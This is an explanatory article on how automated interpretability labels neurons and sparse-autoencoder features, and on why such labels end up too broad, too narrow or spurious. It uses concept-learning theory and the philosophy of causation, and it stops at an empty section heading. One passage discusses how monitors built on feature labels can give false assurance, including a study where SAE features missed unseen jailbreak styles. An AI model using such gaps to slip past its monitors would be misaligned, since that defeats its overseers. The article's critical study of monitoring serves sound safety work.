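# Choosing the right level of abstraction in natural language explanations of model behavior

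## What a description of a model claims, and how it can miss

Automated interpretability uses language models to explain, in ordinary language, what happens inside other neural networks. A language model such as GPT-4 turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. Nobody designed those numbers to have a readable meaning, so researchers record which texts make a given part of the network respond, show some of those texts to a second language model, and ask it for a short description that sums them up, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". The description is useful only if it also holds for texts outside the sample. Most samples fit several descriptions, some more general than others, and finding the right level of abstraction means choosing among them.

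### The parts that get a description

The smallest part of a model that researchers usually describe is a neuron. Feldhus and Kopf's survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), defines it as one of the intermediate dimensions of a feed-forward layer, a block that recurs many times in the network. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the neuron produces a number, its activation, and it counts as active when that number is positive. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several kinds of text with nothing evident in common. A model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them, and a one-sentence description of any single neuron tends to leave something out.

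The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version. If x is the list of activations, an encoder computes

z = ReLU(E(x − a) + b),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original as x̂ = Dz + a. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets a and b to make

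‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes large entries in z and so pushes most of them to zero, with λ setting the balance. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is what that feature contributes to the rebuilt list. Features are usually easier to describe than neurons, but there are a great many of them: Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. No team of people could label that many by hand.

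At the broadest level, a description may cover a whole behavior, such as why a model suggested one diagnosis over another. Such a description usually names something in the prompt, which need not correspond to any single neuron or feature.

### Collect, describe, score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard procedure, and OpenAI released the descriptions it produced for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version for SAE features, which works as follows.

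1. They pass 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record when each feature is active.
2. For each feature they pick 40 extracts of 32 tokens on which it is active, and mark the active tokens and their strength.
3. A language model, the explainer, reads the extracts and writes a short description.
4. Another model, the scorer, receives the description and a mixture of texts, and predicts which of them activate the feature. The share it gets right becomes the description's score.

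Some scorers predict how strongly the feature activates on each token (simulation), and others predict only whether it activates on a text as a whole (detection). Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features costs about $200. The method has changed little since. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) show the explainer ten documents with different levels of activation, ask for a description of at most 20 words, and have the scorer sort 50 documents by how strongly the feature should activate.

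A score of this kind depends on the texts as well as the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features on different random samples of the same corpus. For three of the four scores tested, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance.

### What a description covers

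The neuron description "references to the 1980s" is a claim about every text that refers to the 1980s, including texts that nobody has tried or written. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a description as the name of a set of texts, and takes it to mean that the neuron is active on all the texts in that set and on no others. This set is the description's coverage. It is usually infinite, so a test can only sample it. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2001", "the year before 2002" and any number of longer phrases with the same meaning. The set's boundary can also be unclear. Readers differ over whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, and Huang and colleagues had to stipulate that it does.

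Two numbers measure how well the coverage matches the unit. Let C be the tested texts that the description covers, and A the tested texts on which the unit is active. Then

precision = |C ∩ A| / |C| and recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|.

Precision is the share of covered texts on which the unit is active, and recall is the share of activating texts that the description covers. (Feldhus and Kopf call them purity and coverage, where "coverage" is a share and not a set of texts.)

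A description can score well even when it is too broad. In OpenAI's early work, researcher Leo Gao found a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet the description "all instances of *stop*" earned a high score. A simplified example with invented numbers has a feature that is active only on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In a collection of texts, 100 contain "stop" and 20 of those activate the feature, 12 with "don't" and 8 with "won't".

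| Description | Texts covered | Of these, active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0.6 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

Only the full description is at the right level of abstraction. "The word *stop*" is too broad. It covers every activating text, but four out of five of the texts it covers don't activate. "*Stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Every text it covers activates, but it misses 8 others that do.

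### Too broad, too narrow, or spurious

The choice of extracts in the second step of the procedure can make the explainer's description too narrow or too broad. Paulo and colleagues found that when the explainer saw only the texts with the strongest activations, it often wrote concise, specific descriptions that failed on texts with weaker ones. Extracts taken evenly from all levels of activation sometimes led to descriptions too broad to be informative. Scoring is also biased toward broad descriptions. Few texts in a random sample contain "stop", so a scorer using the description "the word *stop*" will seldom see a text that shows the description is too broad. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because features in larger SAEs are more specific and a loose description then covers far more than it should.

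*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalog of SAE features, labeled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. It activates on the programming language Dart and a few of its standard objects. This example was selected to promote a competing method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show how far a plausible label can be from what activates the feature. A description can also be too broad and too narrow at once. Huang and colleagues examined a neuron described as "days of the week" that was active on "Wednesday", inactive on "Thursday", and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

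Precision and recall will reveal both of these errors if the test contains the right texts. They cannot reveal a spurious description, one whose property happens to accompany the real trigger in the data at hand. Suppose that all 20 activating texts in the "stop" example are song lyrics and the other 80 are traffic reports. "*Stop* in song lyrics" then has precision 1 and recall 1, as the correct description does, so those 100 texts cannot distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires texts that the collection lacks, such as a traffic report that says "don't stop on the bridge" or a lyric in which the singer tells someone to stop. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 descriptions, it similarly warned that even high-scoring ones might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text because they only describe a correlation.

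*SAEExplainer* reports a likely example of a spurious description. One feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but texts that fit the label failed to activate it. The actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "hates" is a third-person singular verb, the label could also be called too broad, and in practice the two errors are often hard to tell apart. The difference matters for the repair, because a broad description needs an extra condition, while a spurious one names the wrong property and needs replacing. In this case, adding conditions about grammar would never have led to film titles.

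Some units have no tidy description. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature that appears to detect tokens beginning with "S". It is active on most of them but not on "short", which has its own feature. Because "short" always begins with "S", the SAE can include that information in the "short" feature and leave the general one off. The reconstruction is just as good, and the training penalty is lower because fewer features are active. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of an "S" feature that misses an arbitrary 5 percent of such tokens. The description "tokens beginning with S" would then have precision 0.95, and the only way to improve on that is to add a list of exceptions. The longer description would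 predict activations more accurately but tell a reader less about what the feature is for, so whether it is better depends on its intended use.

### What activates a unit, what it does, and what caused a behavior

So far a description has been a claim about a unit's inputs. A unit also affects what the model writes next, and a correct description of its inputs may not specify that effect. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on periods. It might be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be keeping count of sentences. "Active on periods" is true in both cases. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses, and only an experiment that changes the neuron's activation can show which it is.

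Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, while the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern. An explainer that looks at the output can simply notice those words, whereas one that looks only at the activating texts has to reconstruct the computation that led the model to predict them. Some researchers want a single label to describe both the activation and the effect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve the term "feature" for structures whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Labels from the collect-and-describe procedure have been shown to meet, at most, the first condition.

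Saying what caused a behavior also means claiming that the model would have answered differently without that cause. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, imagines a family doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis and asks, "Why do you think that?" Ideally, the reply is that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common in the patient's age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a smaller group in which the usual pattern does not hold, and so can see the mistake. "The symptoms suggested iron deficiency" might have been just as true, but it would have hidden the mistake, as would a list of thousands of activations. The scenario is part of a research proposal, and no existing system works this way, but it supplies a standard for the right level of detail, which is that readers should be able to notice when the model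 has gone wrong. Barez suggests starting with a general account and letting the reader ask for more.

### What an auditor stands to lose

The errors matter most to someone who relies on the description without seeing the activations. Dugan and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text that explains each verdict by listing the features that contributed most, with their descriptions, so that an instructor or peer reviewer can inspect the reasons. They discard features whose descriptions score below a threshold, but they compute that score on the detector's training texts. A spurious description that fits those texts would still pass, and a student could end up contesting a reason that had nothing to do with the verdict.

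In safety work, the danger is false assurance. An auditor who finds a feature labeled "harmful requests" may monitor it and treat its inactivity as evidence that no harmful request has come in. That evidence is weak if the feature is active on only some harmful requests. Because the label also covers requests on which the feature is inactive, it has low precision as a description of the feature. Those same missed requests give the feature low recall as a detector of harmful requests. In general, the label's precision as a description is the feature's recall as a detector, and vice versa.

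An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that such gaps occur in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for harmful intent in prompts to a Gemma model, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. A simple linear classifier over all the activations of a layer was nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak it had not been trained on. The best single SAE feature did much worse and failed even on the training prompts. Combinations of about 20 features handled the training prompts but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of jailbreak. Smith and colleagues tested features as detectors and did not grade descriptions of them. They also leave open whether the SAE missed a concept that the model has or the model has no single concept of harmful intent. In either case, an auditor would have found no feature in those SAEs that deserved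 the plain label "harmful requests".

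## How far to generalize from examples: concept-learning theory

An explainer reads a few dozen extracts and writes a description that covers texts it has never seen. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists studied this step from examples to a general rule long before anyone labeled neurons. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who sees a Dalmatian named Max run past and hears an adult call him a "dog". The word might mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all mammals, all spotted things, all running things, only Max, or even all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Max fits all these meanings, yet two-year-olds usually arrive at roughly the right one.

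### Many rules fit the same examples

More examples remove some of the rival meanings, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that they never remove all of them. In his example, an object is "grue" if someone observes it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first observed after that date.

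The same construction can be applied to descriptions of a unit. Suppose a feature is active on all the legal clauses in a sample and on nothing else. The description "legal clauses in the texts already sampled, and recipes in all other texts" then has precision 1 and recall 1. Nobody would propose it, but we can't reject it based on the recorded activations. Goodman preferred "green" because it had a long record of use in successful predictions, which "grue" lacks.

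Around 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell developed a procedure for finding a rule from examples. It starts with a list of hypotheses and crosses out each one that an example contradicts. The remaining hypotheses are called the version space. Because hypotheses can be ordered from specific to general, a learner only needs to keep track of the most specific and most general ones that fit the examples.

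Suppose a description can contain any combination of three conditions: the word is "stop", the word before it ends in "n't", and the text is a song lyric. That gives eight hypotheses, including the one with no conditions, and the first example below fits all eight.

| Text | Unit active? | Hypotheses left | Most specific | Most general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "don't stop", in a lyric | Yes | 8 | "Stop" after "n't" in lyrics | Any text |
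| "won't stop", in a traffic report | Yes | 4 | "Stop" after "n't" | Any text |
| "the next stop", in a traffic report | No | 2 | "Stop" after "n't" | Any word after "n't" |
| "don't go", in a lyric | No | 1 | "Stop" after "n't" | "Stop" after "n't" |

Activating texts remove hypotheses that are too narrow, and inactive texts remove hypotheses that are too broad. A near-miss inactive text can eliminate more hypotheses than an unrelated one. "The next stop" eliminated two, whereas a weather report without "stop" or "n't" would have eliminated only "any text".

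The procedure ends with a single answer only because the list was so short. If any set of texts could be the right one, and three of ten texts are known to activate the unit, then 128 sets fit the evidence. Each of the other seven texts is in exactly 64 of those sets, so the examples don't help predict whether it activates the unit. Mitchell concluded that a learner needs a bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). The rest of the theory is largely about which bias to have.

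### What positive examples cannot rule out

The explainer usually reads only extracts that activate the unit it is describing. Such extracts cannot rule out a description that is too broad. In the second row of the table, "any text" fits both activating examples and would fit every further one.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that some collections of languages can't be learned just from examples of strings in the language. In his setting, as *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* describes it, a learner receives strings from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. Every string in the language appears eventually. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always right. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on a collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language.

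Suppose the right answer is either "texts that mention dogs", which covers infinitely many texts, or some finite list of texts. A learner that never guesses "texts that mention dogs" fails when that is the answer. By the time a learner does guess it, the learner has seen only a finite list of texts, and the right answer may be exactly that list. If so, the same texts keep recurring, and none of them ever contradicts the guess. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) identifies this problem, over-generalization, as the central difficulty of learning from positive examples.

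Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which collections of languages avoid this problem. Each language L in the collection must have a finite "tell-tale" set T of its own strings, such that no language in the collection contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen T, guessing L is safe, because no narrower candidate fits. The categories "Dalmatians", "dogs" and "animals" meet this condition. A single poodle is a tell-tale for "dogs", since it rules out "Dalmatians", and a seal is a tell-tale for "animals". A learner can therefore guess the narrowest category that fits and widen it when an example falls outside it. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) adds that the learner must also have a way to find the tell-tale sets.

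Descriptions with exceptions can easily violate Angluin's condition. One example is the collection containing "all tokens beginning with S" and every version that leaves out one token, such as "all tokens beginning with S except *short*", if there are infinitely many tokens beginning with S. However many activating tokens the learner has seen, some token has yet to appear, and the description that excludes it is narrower and still fits. The learner can never tell whether a missing token is an exception or just hasn't appeared yet. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) shows that collections of this kind become learnable if the learner may give a short list of answers. Here the learner can list the rule without exceptions and the rule minus the first token in some fixed order that has not yet appeared. Eventually one of these two answers is right and stays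 right. The SAE features that absorb "short" follow this pattern of a rule with an exception, so an explainer that had to give one description from activating examples alone could not be sure of describing them correctly, however many examples it read.

Researchers can get more information than Gold's learner had. Gold noted that more collections of languages become learnable if the learner also sees strings from outside the language, or can ask whether a given string belongs to it. Anyone with access to a model can do both by feeding it a text and reading off the activation. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) mentions that Peng and colleagues studied a learner that also sees a trace of the computation by which a machine accepts each string. With those traces, languages across the whole Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of grammars by complexity, become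 identifiable. So designers who give an explainer only activating extracts are imposing a restriction they could lift.

### The size principle

Even positive examples carry more information than Gold's argument uses if the learner knows how they were chosen. If three people in a row point to Dalmatians and say "fep", a listener will suspect that "fep" means Dalmatian. "Dog" fits the examples just as well, but if "fep" meant "dog", it would be odd for three dogs picked at random all to be Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum call this a suspicious coincidence and measure it with a framework that Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths had developed earlier.

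Let |h| be the number of things that hypothesis h covers. If h is true and each example is an independent random draw from those things, any particular one has probability 1/|h| of coming up. The probability of a particular series of n examples is therefore

p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ,

or zero if h fails to cover one of them. This is the size principle. Narrow hypotheses assign more probability to the examples they cover, and their advantage grows exponentially with n. Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the prior, meaning how plausible h was beforehand, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

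Take a small world with 10 Dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals. The learner starts out expecting new words to name things like dogs.

| Hypothesis | Size | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 10 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Dogs | 100 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Animals | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

After one example, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.05/10 = 0.005, 0.90/100 = 0.009 and 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. Dividing each by their sum gives the fourth column. Each further Dalmatian multiplies the odds of "Dalmatians" over "dogs" by ten, even though every Dalmatian is also a dog. If the three examples are a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt, the probability of "Dalmatians" drops to zero and that of "dogs" rises to 0.9999.

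To decide whether a new object is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that cover it. The probability that a poodle is a fep is about 0.64 after one Dalmatian example and falls to about 0.02 after three. The prior matters because if every possible set of objects started out equally plausible, the most probable hypothesis would always be the smallest set that fits, which is the list of examples itself. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that such a learner would never generalize.

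### Do people reason this way?

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the prediction on 22 students. Participants saw photographs of one or three "feps", a word from a puppet's language, and picked the other feps from 24 test photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The three examples were sometimes nearly identical, such as three Dalmatians, and sometimes different dogs or different animals. A later experiment repeated the task with 36 children aged three and four, using toys. Some children heard a single object named three times and others heard three objects named once each, so that all of them heard the word equally often.

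The table gives the share of test objects that participants accepted as feps, averaged over the three domains: dogs, peppers and trucks. It uses dogs as the example for all three.

| Examples shown | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
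| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Both groups narrowed the meaning sharply after three similar examples, as the size principle predicts. Simply hearing the word three times did not have that effect on the children. When Xu and Tenenbaum removed only the size principle from their model, it no longer narrowed the meaning after three examples.

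Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) proposed instead that seeing three Dalmatians side by side leads people to compare them and notice the details they share. Outside the laboratory, people usually meet examples one at a time. With all the examples in view, Spencer and colleagues got the original result: adults accepted 48 percent of the other dogs after one example and 11 percent after three. When the three examples appeared one after another, for a second each, the pattern reversed, with 31 percent accepted after one example and 53 percent after three. The size principle predicts an even narrower reading after six examples, but participants who saw six in sequence still accepted 52 percent.

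The reversal looked less damaging after Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the two teams' procedures differed in other ways too. They ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each, varying the timing of the examples, the order and grouping of the trials, and the labels. They reproduced both the original effect and the reversal, and only the order of the trials reliably predicted the size of the effect. The effect was large (1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations) when the single-example trials came first, whether the examples appeared together or in sequence, but it vanished or reversed when the three-example trials came first. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants who had already seen three chili peppers treated the single pepper as a fourth example, and so generalized narrowly from it too. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) also found the effect with both kinds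 of timing in an unpublished online study.

The supplementary experiments by Spencer and colleagues also support this. When three-example trials came first and the examples appeared side by side, the gap between one and three examples was only 8 points in one experiment and 4 in the other, compared with 38 in their main replication. Timing therefore seems a poor explanation of the dispute. But if participants were counting peppers across trials, a new label on the single pepper should have stopped them, and it made no difference. Lewis and Frank guess that people paid little attention to the labels.

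### A preference for the middle level

After a single Dalmatian, the size principle favors "Dalmatians" over "dogs" by ten to one, yet most adults chose "dogs". The prior of 0.90 explains this choice in the worked example. The psychological basis for that prior comes from Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, who described a basic level of categories in 1976. "Dog", which falls between "Dalmatian" and "animal", is at this level, as are "truck" and "pepper". Basic-level categories are intermediate in size and do well on many measures of usefulness. Rosch and colleagues also found that adults almost always use the basic-level word when they name an object spontaneously.

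Xu and Tenenbaum tried two priors. The first favored distinctive categories, whose members resemble each other much more than they resemble anything else. Participants' similarity ratings had produced a cluster of dogs with a good deal of white in their coats, slightly smaller than the cluster of all dogs. Three random dogs will often all belong to the white-coated cluster, and the size principle then wrongly gives that cluster a higher likelihood than "dogs". The distinctiveness prior corrected this by giving "dogs" nearly six times as much weight as the white-coated cluster. With this prior, the model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the adults' answers. The second prior also multiplied the weight of the three basic-level words by ten, which raised the correlation to 0.99.

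For the children, the extra factor did not improve the fit. Xu and Tenenbaum take this as a sign that the preference for basic-level words may develop as people learn how others use words. A language model trained on human writing has had many chances to learn the same preference, though these experiments did not test that.

Such a habit would suit only some units. Features in larger SAEs tend to be more specific, so a prior based on everyday naming would bias their descriptions toward words that are too broad. The choice of prior matters a lot when there are few examples. If the priors in the worked example were 0.50 for Dalmatians, 0.45 for dogs and 0.05 for animals, a single Dalmatian would raise the probability of "Dalmatians" to 0.92, compared with 0.36 under the original priors.

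### Short descriptions

Another common bias favors the shorter of two descriptions that fit the examples equally well. The reason, from learning theory, is that there are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so there is less chance that any of them fits by luck.

Suppose there are |H| hypotheses to choose from, and a learner picks one that agrees with m randomly drawn texts, some active and some not. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a share ε of all texts has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, and so at most e^(−εm), of agreeing with every one of them. The chance that any such hypothesis in the list does so is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis is wrong on no more than

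ε = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

of further texts drawn the same way.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word descriptions and 10⁸⁰ possible twenty-word ones. To guarantee an error of at most 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, a five-word description has to agree with about 490 texts and a twenty-word description with about 1,870. An explainer that reads 40 extracts has far too few for either. These figures are pessimistic because most strings of words are nonsense that no explainer would write. Testing on fresh texts also greatly reduces the number needed. A description fixed before the test texts are drawn counts as a list of one, so ln |H| is zero and 30 texts without an error give the same guarantee.

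Few descriptions of units are free of errors, so a practical rule has to trade length against mistakes. The minimum description length principle does this by adding the number of bits in the description to the number of bits needed to list its exceptions. In the "stop" example from the previous section, 12 of the 100 texts containing "stop" activated the feature where the word followed "don't", and 8 where it followed "won't". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word of a description takes about 13 bits. The last column scales the sample down to 25 texts, and both totals ignore the few bits needed to state how many exceptions there are.

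| Description | Words, in bits | Exceptions, in bits | Total for 100 texts | Total for 25 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 40 | 69 | 109 | 56 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 40 | 36 | 76 | 48 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 66 | 0 | 66 | 66 |
| "Stop" in song lyrics | 53 | 0 | 53 | 53 |

Among the first three descriptions, the principle selects the correct one with 100 texts, because its two extra words add 27 bits and save 36. With 25 texts, those words save only 8 bits, so the principle selects the description that is too narrow. This is reasonable because a small sample gives weak support for an extra condition. The fourth row is less reassuring. The principle selects the spurious description from the previous section because it fits perfectly and is shorter than the correct one.

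The length of a description also depends on the language. In English, "grue" needs a long definition that mentions "green", "blue" and a date. In a language whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before the date, and green otherwise), "green" would need an equally long definition, "grue if observed before the date, and bleen otherwise". A preference for short descriptions would lead speakers of that language to expect emeralds first observed after the date to be blue.

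Theorists reply that description lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by no more than the length of a translation manual between them, which stays fixed as the data grow. But that manual could easily be longer than a twenty-word label. This is a practical problem when labeling a network's units, because what is simple to say in English need not be simple for the network. A network may have a single feature for something that English can express only in a clumsy paragraph, and the shortest English label that roughly fits may then name a neighboring concept.

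### When the examples are not random

The size principle depends on the examples being random draws from the concept. Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people notice when this isn't true. In one condition, a teacher called three similar objects feps. In another, the teacher named one and then offered the child a sticker for finding two more. Children chose objects that looked like the first, so both conditions produced essentially the same three examples. But a child who doesn't know what "fep" means can't draw at random from the feps. Children and adults both read the word narrowly in the first condition and more broadly in the second.

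That is the correct response, because when the choice of examples does not depend on the concept, the likelihood is 1 for every hypothesis that fits them and 0 for the rest. Three Dalmatians, or thirty, then leave "Dalmatians", "dogs" and "animals" at their priors of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The evidence that people make this adjustment is decent but not overwhelming. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the comparison in five experiments and found the same difference, but smaller. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when told explicitly that the examples were random draws, but even then not consistently.

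Explainers often read examples that are far from random. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the descriptions on Neuronpedia appear to have been based on the texts with the strongest activations. A rival method, MaxAct*, stores the 1,000 strongest and draws 15 of those at random. Xu and Tenenbaum were writing about words, but their condition applies here too, and selecting the strongest activations violates it. Suppose a feature is active on all dogs but most active on Dalmatians. Its top three examples will be Dalmatians. A feature active only on Dalmatians has the same top three, so the examples do little to tell the two features apart.

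The worked example can show how little the extra examples add. Suppose the 1,000 animals come in 100 kinds of ten, with ten of those kinds being breeds of dog, and suppose every feature is most active on one kind, which is equally likely to be any kind it covers. If the feature covers only Dalmatians, the top three are certain to be Dalmatians. If it covers dogs, the chance is 1 in 10, and if it covers animals, 1 in 100. Bayes' rule then gives 0.36, 0.64 and 0.004, the same result as for one random Dalmatian, so the second through tenth examples add nothing. An explainer that treated the top three as random draws would assign 98 percent probability to "Dalmatians", although the evidence still favors "dogs". Its description would be too narrow, as Paulo and colleagues found when their explainer was given only the strongest examples.

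*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) comes close to this point. It warns that the single strongest example may not be typical of what activates a feature, and labels each feature from its top ten instead. This guards against one atypical example, but all ten still come from the top of the range. The random draw in MaxAct* has a similar limit, since it supports a conclusion about the 1,000 strongest activations but not about what the weaker ones have in common.

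Weak activations may be noise for some units, but ignoring them changes the claim. "Dalmatians" would then describe only where the feature is strongly active, and the description should include the threshold for "strongly." *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) states its thresholds. For each neuron in an image-recognition network, images that reach at least 80 percent of the neuron's peak activation count as positive examples, and images with some activation but no more than 20 percent of the peak count as negative. The method discards all other images, including those with no activation, then searches for a logical formula that covers the positives and excludes the negatives. Having negative examples avoids Gold's problem. But if a neuron responded strongly to Dalmatians and weakly to poodles, the poodles would be negatives,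 and the search would favor "Dalmatians" over "dogs" by design.

The size principle applies again if examples are drawn at random from all the texts that activate a unit, but the size of a hypothesis is then the number of texts it covers in the collection being sampled. If nine out of ten dogs mentioned in that collection are Dalmatians, three random examples will all be Dalmatians about 73% of the time (0.9³) even if the unit covers every breed, so they are weak evidence about whether it covers other breeds. The correct and spurious descriptions of the "stop" feature cover the same 20 texts, so they have the same size, and no number of random draws from that collection will distinguish them.

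## How specific a cause should be: the philosophical debate

Philosophers of causation also have to choose between general and specific descriptions, and they do it by asking what would have happened if things had been different. This question can distinguish between descriptions that fit the recorded examples equally well. In the "stop" example, all the activating texts were song lyrics, but the feature either would or would not be active on "don't stop" in a traffic report.

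### The pigeon

The standard example comes from Stephen Yablo's paper "Mental Causation" (1992). A pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet chip, and she pecks. The chip is scarlet, red and colored, so any of these properties might be the cause. "Scarlet" seems too specific, because she would also have pecked at a crimson chip, and "colored" seems too general, because she would have ignored a blue one. Yablo used the term "proportional" for a cause that avoids both faults, as "red" does here.

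Yablo's larger aim was to show how thoughts can cause actions. When a monkey intends to reach for something and does, a skeptic may object that the underlying brain state was enough to move the arm, so the intention caused nothing. If proportionality matters, the exact brain state is too specific to be the cause, like "scarlet", because the monkey would still have reached if slightly different neural activity had carried the same intention.

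Ezra Rubenstein's survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* gives Yablo's definition of a proportional cause as one that is both "enough" and "required" for its effect. One event screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first happened without the second. A cause is enough if it screens off every more specific version of itself, and required if no more general version screens it off. Sophie would also have pecked at a red chip of another shade, so red screens off scarlet, and scarlet is not required. She would not have pecked at a colored chip that wasn't red, so colored does not screen off red, and colored is not enough.

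The table applies the idea to different chips. Each of the last three columns shows what Sophie would do if she pecked at exactly the things that column's word covers.

| Change to the scarlet chip | Does Sophie peck? | "Scarlet" | "Red" | "Colored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it larger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make it crimson | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make it blue | No | No | No | Yes |
| Make it colorless | No | No | No | No |

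Only "red" is right in every row. The crimson chip rules out "scarlet", and the blue chip rules out "colored". The other two changes fit all three words, so an experimenter who tried only those couldn't tell which level was right. Researchers who edit a language model's prompt to find the cause of a behavior also need edits that distinguish between broader and narrower descriptions of that cause.

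Rubenstein credits Timothy Williamson with a probabilistic version, which is close to precision and recall. A cause c is too general for an effect e to the extent that P(e | c) is low, and too specific to the extent that P(e | not c) is high. If c is "the description covers this text" and e is "the unit is active", P(e | c) is the description's precision. But philosophers evaluate these probabilities over all relevant situations, including ones nobody has recorded.

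### Variables and interventions

James Woodward restated proportionality in terms of variables, which are anything that can take at least two values. In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard, 2020), Red is 1 if the chip is red and 0 if it is another color, and Peck is 1 if Sophie pecks and 0 if she doesn't. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, independently of its usual causes and without directly changing anything else. "She pecked because the chip was red" then means that Red was 1 and Peck = Red, so an intervention setting Red to 0 would have prevented the peck.

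A good causal variable is one whose changes correspond to changes in the effect. Rubenstein's survey divides this requirement into accuracy, exhaustivity and parsimony. It illustrates all three with a platform that can hold up to 1,000 kg and has collapsed under 1,600 kg.

| Values of the cause variable | Fault |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 kg, or not | None |
| 1,600 kg, or any other weight | Inaccurate: 1,200 kg would also have caused a collapse |
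| 1,600 kg, or 800 kg | Not exhaustive: it leaves out all other weights |
| The exact weight | Not parsimonious: the difference between 1,600 and 1,601 kg is idle |

In *Proportionality* (2021), a short statement of his later view, Woodward distinguishes causal claims that are false from those that leave something out. The claim that Sophie pecked because of the presence of color is false, because it implies that she would peck at blue. The claim that the scarlet color made her peck leaves out the fact that she would also peck at other reds. Omission is a matter of degree, so this claim can be true and still be a poorer explanation than the claim about red. On Huang and colleagues' strict reading, however, a description of a unit that is too narrow is false as well as incomplete.

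### The contrast being asked about

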